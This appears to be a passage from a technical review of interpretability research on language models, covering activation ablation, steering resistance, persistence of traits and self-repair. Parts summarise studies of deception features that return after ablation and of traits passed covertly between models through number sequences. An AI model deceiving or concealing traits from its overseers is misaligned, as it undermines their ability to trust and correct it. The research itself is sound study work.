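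All three results are behavioural, so they can't rule out that a model might hold a number in its cache and fail to use it when asked. Checking this would require looking for the number in the activations. The study also includes no models from after April 2025. Still, for the models tested, the games are little evidence that an instruction to imagine something creates a lasting hidden state.

### Recovery while the steering continues

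A state can also persist by returning while something is still pushing it away. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain ordinary tasks while steering every generated token towards an unrelated feature. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly sensible explanation.

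The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance, and it was rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 replies without steering. The count includes only explicit restarts, so the smaller models may have recovered in other ways.

To test whether the text alone could trigger a restart, McKenzie and colleagues gave the opening of steered replies to the same model without steering. This is the run in the table above that keeps the steered words and recomputes the cache. The model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering, and about 95% of the corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading the off-topic words is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and steering hinders the process.

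Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. In 447 of these episodes, the researchers scored the relevance of the rest of the reply while steering continued. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as the model's correction, and 54.5 after the correction itself. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from an internal mechanism, or the model's own correction may be more helpful context than a generic passage. One could distinguish these explanations by keeping the words of the correction and recomputing their keys and values without the preceding steering.

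McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 features that respond differently when a reply matches its question and when it doesn't. Setting them to zero cut the share of replies with more than one attempt by a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful recovery fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features of similar activity instead gave a recovery rate of 4.2%, which was within the margin of error of the original 3.8%. So the 26 features contribute to restarts, although most restarts happen without them. They may help the model detect that its text is off topic, which wouldn't require it to monitor its own activations. And since the original question stays in the prompt, a return to it is weak evidence that the model had stored the topic anywhere else.

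### Weak and strong persistence

A persona has several parts, and testing the persistence of each part separately can be misleading. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) give the example of an agent (a language model together with software that manages its prompts, memory and tools) that has a name, a role and a constraint on what it may do. Suppose only the name is active at one step, only the role at the next, and only the constraint at the one after. Every part appears during the three steps, but the agent never has all of them available at once.

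Perrier and Bennett score persistence in two ways. They divide a run into windows of a few steps. Weak persistence is the fraction of windows in which each part is active at some step, and strong persistence is the fraction in which all parts are active at the same step. The strong score can never exceed the weak one, but the gap can be as large as 1. If the parts are two constraints, one active on even steps and the other on odd steps, every two-step window contains both, so weak persistence is 1 and strong persistence is 0. The agent will pass a test of each constraint in turn but fail any task that needs both for a single decision.

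They also propose comparing the length of the shortest window that satisfies each condition. If every part appears within three steps, but it takes a twelve-step window to include a single step with all of them, the ratio is 4.

The proposal is theoretical, and Perrier and Bennett don't report measurements. They also count a part as active if, for instance, the relevant words are in the model's context, which shows only that the model could have used them. If researchers had a direction for each part, they could apply the same scores to activations and count a part as active when the projection onto its direction exceeds a threshold. Averages over a whole reply would not work, because an anxious tone early on and a claim to be a bootcamp graduate at the end could give high averages for both parts even if the two were never high at the same token.

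### Recovery after retraining

The corresponding test over training steps is to damage the state, train the model further, and see whether the state returns. In *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025), the state was a tendency towards deception, defined as producing a false statement when the prompt called for one. The model was DistilGPT-2, which is very small, with 82 million parameters. Kapelko used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active on 1,000 deceptive statements than on 1,000 true ones, removed up to 50 of them, and then trained the model for five passes on the deceptive statements alone. He repeated this ten times.

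The deception score fell sharply after each ablation and recovered within a few passes of training, often to above its starting point. Over the ten cycles, perplexity rose from 41.5 to 56.5, meaning the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread widely through the network and regenerates through other pathways.

The experiment can't distinguish regeneration from relearning, because the training data taught the behaviour that the ablation was supposed to remove. A model that had never produced such statements would probably have learned to produce them too. The deception score is also based on feature activations, not on how often the model makes false statements, so its recovery doesn't by itself show that the model resumed making them. The cause of the damage to perplexity is also unclear, because most of it happened during retraining, and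 training a small model repeatedly on one narrow set of statements could degrade it without any ablation.

It would help to ablate random features for comparison, as Kapelko suggests. It would also help to give the same training to a model that never had the trait and see which model learns faster. If the ablated model needs much less training, something useful probably survived, although it might be a general skill, such as following an instruction to say something false, rather than the trait itself. The clearest evidence would be recovery during training on unrelated data, which shouldn't teach the trait, although data that looks unrelated can still transmit it.

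### Traits that pass from model to model

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, studied this kind of transmission, which researchers call subliminal learning. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the outputs made up entirely of digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy generated the numbers used to train the next, and they repeated this for ten generations in three separate lineages.

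When asked to choose an animal, the first owl-loving models always mentioned owls. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 replies. The researchers also measured how far each model's activations had shifted from the original's along an owl direction, which they derived from the other two lineages. At layer 24, this shift was still 57.5% of its initial value in the tenth generation.

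The decay slows over the generations. The projection kept an average of 95.5% of its value per generation between the first and fifth (a half-life of 15 generations) and 98.5% between the fifth and tenth (a half-life of 46). A power law, with a loss of about 7% each time the number of generations doubles, fits better than a constant half-life. Vo and colleagues caution that ten generations aren't enough to tell whether the trait disappears or levels off. They also chose two of the three lineages because an unusually large share of their numbers passed the filter.

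The trait persists across the lineage rather than in any one model's weights. Every generation starts from the same original model, so the trait can pass from one generation to the next only through the numbers. Generated text can similarly carry a persona from token to token after its activations are gone.

When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the standing instruction present throughout training, tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of 180 replies. The projection was still positive for every question, at 26 to 29% of the level in the first owl-loving models. Steering the original model along the tenth generation's own displacement, also without a system prompt, produced mentions of owls in 18.9% of replies, while displacements from control lineages produced none. This shows that the direction can cause the behaviour, but the researchers applied it at 93% of the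 residual stream's usual length, so the result doesn't show that it has any effect at its normal strength in the tenth-generation models.

Neither experiment tests whether a trait survives in the weights of a single model. To test that, a researcher would take a model with the trait, continue training it on human-written text unrelated to the trait, and track both the behaviour and the projection. The researcher would also have to re-estimate the direction during training. Kapelko found that features identified before retraining were no longer valid after it, so a falling projection might mean only that the trait now lies along a different direction.

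## How ablation is done and what its result shows

A state can last a long time without affecting anything the model does, so researchers use ablation to test whether a behaviour depends on it. They replace the activations with uninformative values instead of removing them, because later layers need a number from every neuron and a vector from every attention head. They can choose these values in several ways, which can give very different results.

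### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

The simplest replacement is zero. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that zero is arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. If a neuron usually outputs about 2.5, training has adapted the later layers to a value near 2.5. Zero ablation removes both what the neuron conveys about the current prompt and this steady contribution, so the later layers may malfunction for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

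Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes the variation from prompt to prompt but keeps the steady contribution. The average may still be a value the component never takes, as when a neuron's activation is always either 0 or 5 and the average is 2.5. Mean ablation also preserves anything the reference prompts have in common. If a researcher wants to remove an anxious persona but averages over prompts that all induce it, the anxiety stays in the average.

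Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt, usually a counterfactual one with the same form but a different correct answer. The model actually produces this value on the other prompt, and the value preserves everything the two prompts share. However, it also carries information specific to the other prompt, so it can push the model towards that prompt's answer as well as away from the original one.

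Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the model the lowest average loss on a set of prompts. Researchers have to find this constant by numerical search. Like any constant, it carries no information about which prompt the model is processing. But because the search minimizes the average loss, the remaining damage on those prompts is hard to blame on a badly chosen value.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the input, 1 on the input's counterfactual partner and 2.5 on average, and the neuron feeds the output with a weight of 2. Ablation replaces the neuron's activation $a$ with another value $r$, which changes the output by $w(r-a)$, where $w$ is the weight.

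| Ablation | Replacement | Neuron's contribution | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Resample | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 5 | −1 |

Suppose the output is the score of the right answer, normally 10, and the best wrong answer always scores 8. Zero ablation lowers the output to 4 (10 − 6) and resample ablation lowers it to 6, so the model answers wrongly in both cases. Mean ablation lowers it only to 9, so the model still answers correctly. These results are consistent because five of the six points that zero ablation removes are also present on an average prompt, and only one is specific to this prompt. The model may depend heavily on the neuron but make little use of its information about the prompt.

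### Removing a direction

To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the activation's projection onto it. For an activation $h$ and a unit vector $v$, the result is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, then $h' = (0, 4)$. The operation sets the projection onto $v$ to zero and preserves everything at right angles to $v$. It is therefore zero ablation of a single coordinate and has the same weakness as other zero ablation. A researcher who wants to set the projection to its average $m$ can subtract $(h\cdot v - m)\,v$ instead.

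The vector must have length one. With $v = (2, 0)$, the same formula gives $(3, 4) - 6\,(2, 0) = (-9, 4)$, which reverses and triples the component along $v$ instead of removing it.

Directions for different properties are rarely at exact right angles, so ablating one also removes part of others. If the persona direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a politeness direction, ablating it from an activation that lies entirely along the politeness direction reduces the activation's politeness component by a quarter. Ablation also affects only the layer and tokens where the researcher applies it. Later modules can add the direction back to the residual stream, so keeping it out for a whole forward pass requires repeating the ablation after each of them.

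### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when researchers ablate everything else, or when they insert its activation into a run that would otherwise lack the behaviour. It is specific if ablating it harms this behaviour much more than it harms others.

A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it, and the reverse is also possible. If two heads each supply the right name and the model needs only one of them, each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. But when one head finds the name and another copies it to the output, both may be necessary, though neither is sufficient alone. Ablating one head at a time would miss both heads in the first example. Self-repair, which the next section covers, can hide a component's importance in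 a similar way.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) used the second kind of sufficiency test on GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Munigety ran the model on a sentence with different names, inserted the output of one attention head from the original sentence, and measured how much of the original preference between the two names returned. One head in layer 9 restored 102% of it, while a head in layer 10 had an effect of −54%, pushing the preference the other way. The percentages are therefore not shares of a whole, and 102% doesn't mean that the head produces the preference by itself.

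Specificity matters because a large drop may reflect general damage. Suppose a model stays in its persona in 80% of replies, and in 30% after an ablation. This looks like strong evidence of necessity. But if ablating random components of the same number and kind lowers the rate to 35%, most of the drop would have happened anyway. Li and Subramani's necessity score subtracts this part:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy after random ablation} - \text{accuracy after targeted ablation}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

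In the example it is $(0.35 - 0.30)/0.80$, or about 0.06.

### Circuits that are necessary but not specific

Li and Subramani applied this score to circuits, which are sets of components that supposedly produce a behaviour together. They used five models of up to four billion parameters and six tasks, including two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, school science questions and the name task above. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every component contributed to the right answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit included every component kept for at least half of the prompts. They then ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

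They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components and once with single MLP neurons. They estimated the contributions by two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Consistency in the table below is the median share of a single prompt's top 10% of components that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when the researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate the other five tasks' circuits.

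| Components | Method | Consistency | Necessity (zero / mean ablation) | Specificity gap in points (zero / mean ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

The circuits in the first row are consistent and clearly necessary, but performance on a task drops about as much when another task's circuit is ablated as when its own is, because the circuits share many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of them whole MLP blocks. Li and Subramani think these blocks perform general computations that every task relies on.

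Even the necessity of these circuits is doubtful. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of components for addition included all of them. The random control is supposed to match the circuit in the number and type of its components, but it must come from outside the circuit, where no MLP blocks are left. Ablating every MLP block would probably disable almost any behaviour, so some of the 0.56 may reflect how much a model depends on MLP blocks in general. The RelP circuits, most of which contain fewer MLP blocks, score much lower.

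The neuron circuits are specific, but about 96% of the neurons that matter most for a particular prompt aren't in the task's circuit. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. On the name task, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable, although this removed roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features at once. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

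The circuit found also depends heavily on the estimation method. For heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A circuit reported for a task such as addition may therefore reflect the estimation method more than the task.

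### Double dissociation

If an ablation damages one ability and spares another, the first may be more fragile. A tired person makes mistakes in long division before making mistakes in counting, but this doesn't show that tiredness targets a part of the brain dedicated to division. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs ability A more than B and another kind impairs B more than A. A difference in fragility can't easily explain both results, because the same ability would suffer more each time.

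Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLP blocks mostly fail this test. They compared the circuits in pairs and ablated only the components of one circuit that the other lacked. Ablating the components specific to the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five circuits, ablation harmed the other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. Addition therefore shows a single dissociation, without a matching one in the other direction.

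Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, report a double dissociation between the direction of an activation and its length. They used perturbations of equal size instead of ablations. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, they either rotated the residual stream at random or made it longer or shorter, and chose the amounts so that both changes moved it the same distance. They applied these changes to every token at eight middle layers. At a distance of 5, about a quarter of the stream's usual length, the results were:

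| Perturbation | Increase in loss on ordinary text | Drop in accuracy on subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 3.76 | 1.6 points |
| Change of length | 0.70 | 20.4 points |

Rotation raised the loss 5.4 times as much as changing the length did, but changing the length weakened the model's preference for "the dogs run" over "the dogs runs" far more. The different units of loss and accuracy don't matter, because each comparison between the two perturbations uses a single measure.

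Vardhan and Teja then looked for separate routes by which the damage spreads. Restoring the attention outputs from the undisturbed run removed 28.4% of the loss due to rotation and 15.2% of the loss due to changes of length. Restoring the outputs of LayerNorm, the step that rescales the stream before it enters each module, removed 13.7% of the loss due to rotation and 29.9% of the loss due to changes of length. Neither repair accounts for most of the damage.

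The perturbations also matched in size only where the researchers applied them. By the last layer, the rotated stream was 124 units from its normal position and the rescaled one 39, so part of the extra loss from rotation may come from this larger displacement. The pattern also doesn't hold in TinyLlama, which normalises its activations differently. There, changes in length raised the loss about five times as much as small rotations did, so even a real double dissociation may apply to only one family of models.

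### Ablation after rewording

The effect of an ablation may depend on the sentences researchers used to find the component. The fourth stage of Munigety's five-stage method is a check for this. The stages are to state hypotheses in advance, extract candidate features, test them by intervention, repeat the tests on altered prompts, and try the features as monitors in a deployed system.

The candidates were features from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2's activations during the name task. For each of 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the wrong one. Munigety ablated the ten most selective features one at a time. Before ablation, the model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' scores, averaged about 3.7. Ablating a feature lowered that difference by 0.67 on average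 when the feature's own name was the right answer and had almost no effect otherwise.

That effect is specific, but the features do not appear necessary, since the model was still right on 98.4% of prompts with 15 of them ablated together. Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways. But each prompt has only one right name, and most of the 15 features stand for other names, so the experiment removes fewer relevant features per prompt than the number 15 suggests.

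Munigety then replaced the places and objects in the sentences with new ones. Ablating a feature had an average effect of 0.79 on the new sentences and 0.89 on the originals. The originals had given 0.67 in the earlier experiment, so the difference of 0.10 is only weak evidence that the new places and objects changed the effect.

Rewording the sentence had a larger effect. In the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a book to", ablating a feature lowered the preference by only 0.42, less than both earlier figures. The model could still do the task, with an average preference of 3.22, and the features were nearly as active as before. Their activity still perfectly separated sentences where their name was the right answer from sentences that didn't contain it. Someone who checked only whether the features were active would have concluded that they were robust,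 even though their effect on the answer had roughly halved.

The most selective features also weren't the most important. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was the wrong one, and ablating it had an effect of 0.34. The feature for "Tom" had a ratio of only 10 and an effect of 1.01. Across the ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, which could be chance in so small a sample, but it gives no reason to assume that more selective features have larger effects.

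### Removing a harmful difference by degrees

General damage is a less plausible explanation when removing something makes the model perform better. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, took multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly and rewrote them in ways meant to leave the task unchanged. Some of the rewrites made the model choose a wrong answer. For each of these failures, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token after layer 54 of 64, for both the original and the rewritten question. They then ran the rewritten question again with part of the difference removed:

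$$h(\alpha) = h_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{rewritten}} - h_{\text{original}}).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 0$ the stream at that token is the same as for the original question. The margin in the next table is the right answer's score minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

| Difference remaining | Failures rescued (of 187) | Average gain in margin |
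|---|---|---|
| 75% | 17.6% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 51.3% | 2.27 |
| 25% | 69.0% | 3.48 |
| 0% | 80.7% | 4.79 |

Each quarter of the difference that the researchers removed increased the margin by a similar amount. The number of rescues rose less evenly, presumably because some failures were closer than others to the point where the answer changes. A single all-or-nothing ablation would have given only the last row, which doesn't show this gradual response.

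Hu and colleagues also tested whether any change of the same size would have helped. On 72 of the failures, removing half of the difference rescued 51.4%. Random changes of equal length rescued 2.78%, and random changes at right angles to the difference rescued 1.56%. When they instead enlarged the difference by half for rewritten questions that the model still answered correctly, 9.6% of the answers became wrong.

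These results show that the difference at layer 54 matters for the answer, but they don't identify a general direction for failure. The researchers computed a separate difference for every question, which required the model's activations on the original question. In a later experiment with other questions, they also changed the order of the answer options. Of 32 rewrites that caused a failure in at least one of four orders, 28 did so in only one and none in all four.

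Some of the failures may not have been errors. In an automated check of 100 questions, three of the six kinds of rewrite didn't meet a strict standard for preserving the task. If a rewrite changed the question, moving the activations back towards the original would restore the old question rather than repair a mistake.

### Controls for an ablation

If ablating a persona direction weakens the persona, researchers would need at least four comparisons: ablating random components or directions of equal size, testing unrelated tasks, testing held-out prompts, and trying several replacement values.

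For a direction, "equal size" has to mean removing an equal amount of the activation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation's projection onto a random direction is typically about 1/64 (less than 2%) of the activation's length. If its projection onto the persona direction is 20% of that length, projecting out a random direction will look harmless simply because it removes much less. A fairer control subtracts a random vector with the same length as the component that the persona ablation removed.

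One random draw isn't enough either. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged random units in LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, to see whether its naming errors would resemble those of 81 people with language impairments after a stroke. They searched many layers and amounts of damage for a good match to each patient, then repeated the search with new random units. When they applied random noise to the units' weights, the number of patients with a good match ranged from 74 to 81 over ten repetitions. When they set the weights to zero, it ranged from 48 to 81 over nine. The standard deviation of this number was 5.3% of the average for noise and 23.6% for zeroing.

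Zeroing may not be inherently unstable. A second version of it, which Yang and colleagues say differs from the first mainly in its implementation, had a figure of only 9.5% over six repetitions. Noise can also vary in strength, unlike zeroing, so the search probably had more kinds of damage to choose from with noise. The outcome measured was similarity to patients rather than accuracy. But if the effect of an ablation can change this much with the choice of units, a comparison with a single random set may be misleading.

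Testing the model on unrelated tasks shows whether the damage is general, but only if the model did them well before the ablation. In the experiment with sparse-autoencoder features, Gemma-2-2B was right on 51% of the true-or-false logic prompts, which is about chance. No ablation could have lowered that accuracy by much, so the task would appear unaffected even if the model had lost all ability to reason. The comparison tasks should have similar accuracy before the ablation, and similar margins if possible.

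Testing on held-out prompts shows whether a direction works only on the examples used to build it. For instance, Tiwari and colleagues found a gap between shared and probe-only features, but it narrowed on held-out data. Munigety's results suggest that some held-out prompts should also have a different sentence structure, since new nouns in the same template made little difference.

The choice of replacement value may not matter. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, Li and Subramani found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy lost under zero ablation and under mean ablation. For neurons it was 0.80 to 0.86. The necessity of one set of neuron circuits in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.49 to 0.36 when they switched from zero to mean ablation. If the persona disappears under zero ablation but survives mean ablation, the replies may depend on a steady contribution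 that is present whatever persona the model has.

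## Why a model can compensate for an ablation

An ablation can have no effect even when the behaviour depends on the ablated component. In the previous section's example, two heads each supply the right name, and either is enough. If the output is the larger of their two signals, and each signal is 1, removing either head alone leaves the output at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Because of this redundancy, a null result from a single ablation doesn't show that the component is irrelevant.

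In this example, the second head does nothing new when the first is ablated. In real language models, the remaining components often change what they contribute, so the behaviour partly survives. Researchers call this self-repair. They disagree about whether the remaining components respond to the ablation, or whether the ablation only exposes what those components were already doing.

### The Hydra effect

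*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of a layer's importance. Both are effects on the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the model's most likely next token. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to that logit when everything after the layer stays fixed. Its total effect is how far the logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers run on the altered stream.

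One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of input they may need. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family with 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In most layers and for most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They therefore ablated each layer in turn and added up how much the direct effects of the later layers changed:

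$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later layers}} \left(\text{direct effect after ablation} - \text{direct effect before}\right).$$

At middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of it came from a later attention layer whose contribution grew, which is called the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading token, but lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. The compensation was roughly proportional to what the ablation had removed. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance.

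McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish erasure from true repair. Let $x$ be the contribution of the ablated component, which normally equals $u$. With erasure, a later component always adds $-x$, so the output is zero with or without the ablation. With true repair, a later component adds nothing when $x = u$ and adds $u$ otherwise, so the output is always $u$. Ablating $x$ has no total effect in either case, but only true repair requires a component that switches on when something is missing.

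Models can learn to keep backups without dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network. Dropout had seemed a possible explanation for the backups, but this model's training did not use it.

### Repair of single attention heads

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads. They tested several model families on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

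Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though usually only partial. The amount varied widely from token to token for the same head, and later components sometimes restored more than the ablation had removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation" and described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

The first reason is that a transformer rescales the final residual stream to a standard length before it computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling factor rises by 2% after the ablation. The new logit is $(10 - 0.5) \times 1.02 = 9.69$, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes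 up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication because the ratios are unstable.

The second is a version of erasure at the level of neurons. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output adds $-0.7x$, removing the head lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. A few neurons in the last MLP often accounted for much of the repair, but which neurons did so varied between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

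### Ablations as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair happens mainly because the intact model already contains components that oppose the ablated one, and the ablation weakens this opposition by removing what it responds to. A single ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it shows the effect at only one intervention strength. They therefore vary the strength.

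Their task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. Every true statement has a false partner that differs only in the asserted fact. In each of four models with seven to nine billion parameters, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounts for 53 to 57% of the whole model's effect on the verdict. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. If a researcher replaces the activation with some value $v$, its dose is

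$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value for the partner statement. A dose below −1 exaggerates the partner's signal.

The neuron from the previous section had an activation of 3 on its prompt, 1 on the partner prompt and 2.5 on average. Its midpoint is 2 and its contrast is −2, so the dose is $v - 2$. On the partner prompt the contrast has the opposite sign, so the dose is $2 - v$.

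| Ablation | Dose on the original prompt | Dose on the partner prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |
| Resample (from the other prompt) | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | +0.5 | −0.5 |

In the earlier example, the three ablations lowered the output by 6, 4 and 1 points. These losses are proportional to the doses' distances from +1, which are 3, 2 and 0.5. The ablations gave different results because they moved the neuron by different amounts.

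The three ablations also test different things. Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on the neuron's output at all, and mean ablation tests whether it depends on the neuron's departures from its usual level. Each of these gives the neuron the same value on both prompts, so the neuron can no longer help distinguish them. Resampling from the partner swaps the two values, which tests whether the answer follows the information that distinguishes the prompts. On the partner prompt (right-hand column), zero ablation pushes the neuron further in its original direction, strengthening its signal instead of removing it.

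In real data, the dose of a standard ablation varies from pair to pair. The formula divides by the contrast, so a pair with a small contrast receives a large dose. Mean ablation of a core neuron reached an absolute dose of 5.1 for some pairs. Resampling from a balanced pool of true and false statements is about equally likely to give a dose near +1 (almost no change), when the donor is of the same kind, or near −1, when it is of the opposite kind.

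### Counterweights and relays

To find out what a later unit contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. They set the core to dose $\lambda$, let the rest of the model run, and record the verdict margin (the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's).
2. They do the same on the partner statement, again with the core at dose $\lambda$, and record the later unit's activation there.
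3. They return to the original statement, keep the core at dose $\lambda$, replace the later unit's activation with the one from step 2, and record the margin again.

The unit's contribution $E$ is how much the margin falls from step 1 to step 3. The unit supports the right answer if $E$ is positive and opposes it if $E$ is negative. The core has the same dose in both measurements, so the harm done by the core intervention cancels out.

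According to Ahmad and colleagues, the contribution is a constant plus a slope times the dose:

$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. A relay passes on the core's signal, so its support for the right answer weakens as that signal fades. A counterweight works against the core, and does so less as the signal fades. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest counterweight has a constant of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. The fitted line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at the neutral dose and −0.63 after a full swap. This neuron counts against the right answer throughout, but comparing only the intact model with the full swap would show 2.3 points of apparent compensation.

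They tested 81 directions that come after the core, each corresponding to a neuron or a similar piece of an attention head or MLP. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers chose these directions because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ in the model as a whole. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% of the variance at these new doses in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Llama and Qwen.

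They also applied the method to GPT-2 small and the name task from the previous section. The core was now a pair of "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. Ten heads of the known circuit lie in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven followed the line, all as counterweights. A head already known for copy suppression (lowering the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict) had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the other three heads barely changed, and the third had a curved response that straightened when the researchers controlled the copy-suppression head along with the core.

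### Is the compensation always there?

The gradual response is evidence against a backup that switches on only after damage. Such a backup should stay at its resting level until the core's signal has fallen far enough, and then rise. The counterweights instead oppose the core even in the intact model, and they change by roughly equal amounts for equal changes in dose. The weights also partly predict how strongly a unit opposes the core. A unit's slope tends to be steeper when its input weights align more closely with what the core writes to the residual stream, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models.

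The shape of the response is less certain. A quadratic curve through the same three doses predicted the half doses better than the straight line, with about a sixth of the squared error. A slight bend would not be evidence of a switch. But every point is an average over several hundred pairs of statements, and if a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair, the average would still change gradually. Plotting the response for individual pairs would help show whether this happens.

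Ahmad and colleagues also vouch for the line only between doses of −1 and +1. Beyond −1, the core's activation leaves its natural range and most responses flatten. This matters for their observation that many counterweights eventually switch to supporting the right answer. Of the 53 directions for which they could locate the change of sign, 32 changed only after a full swap.

The evidence also comes from only one true/false task, read at a single token, and one small circuit. Ahmad and colleagues say they haven't ruled out units that have no connection to the core in the intact model and activate only after an ablation.

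In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) provide a check on whether released opposition is enough to explain self-repair. They zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contribute most to retrieving the right name, then divided up the 0.97 logits that the rest of the model restored. Weaker copy suppression by the known suppression heads supplied only 0.32, about a third, and the final rescaling supplied about 0.14. The largest part, 0.51, was the net change in all the other heads and MLPs. This may include weaker opposition from other components that had opposed the right name, such as erasure neurons, so it doesn't prove that any component switched on.

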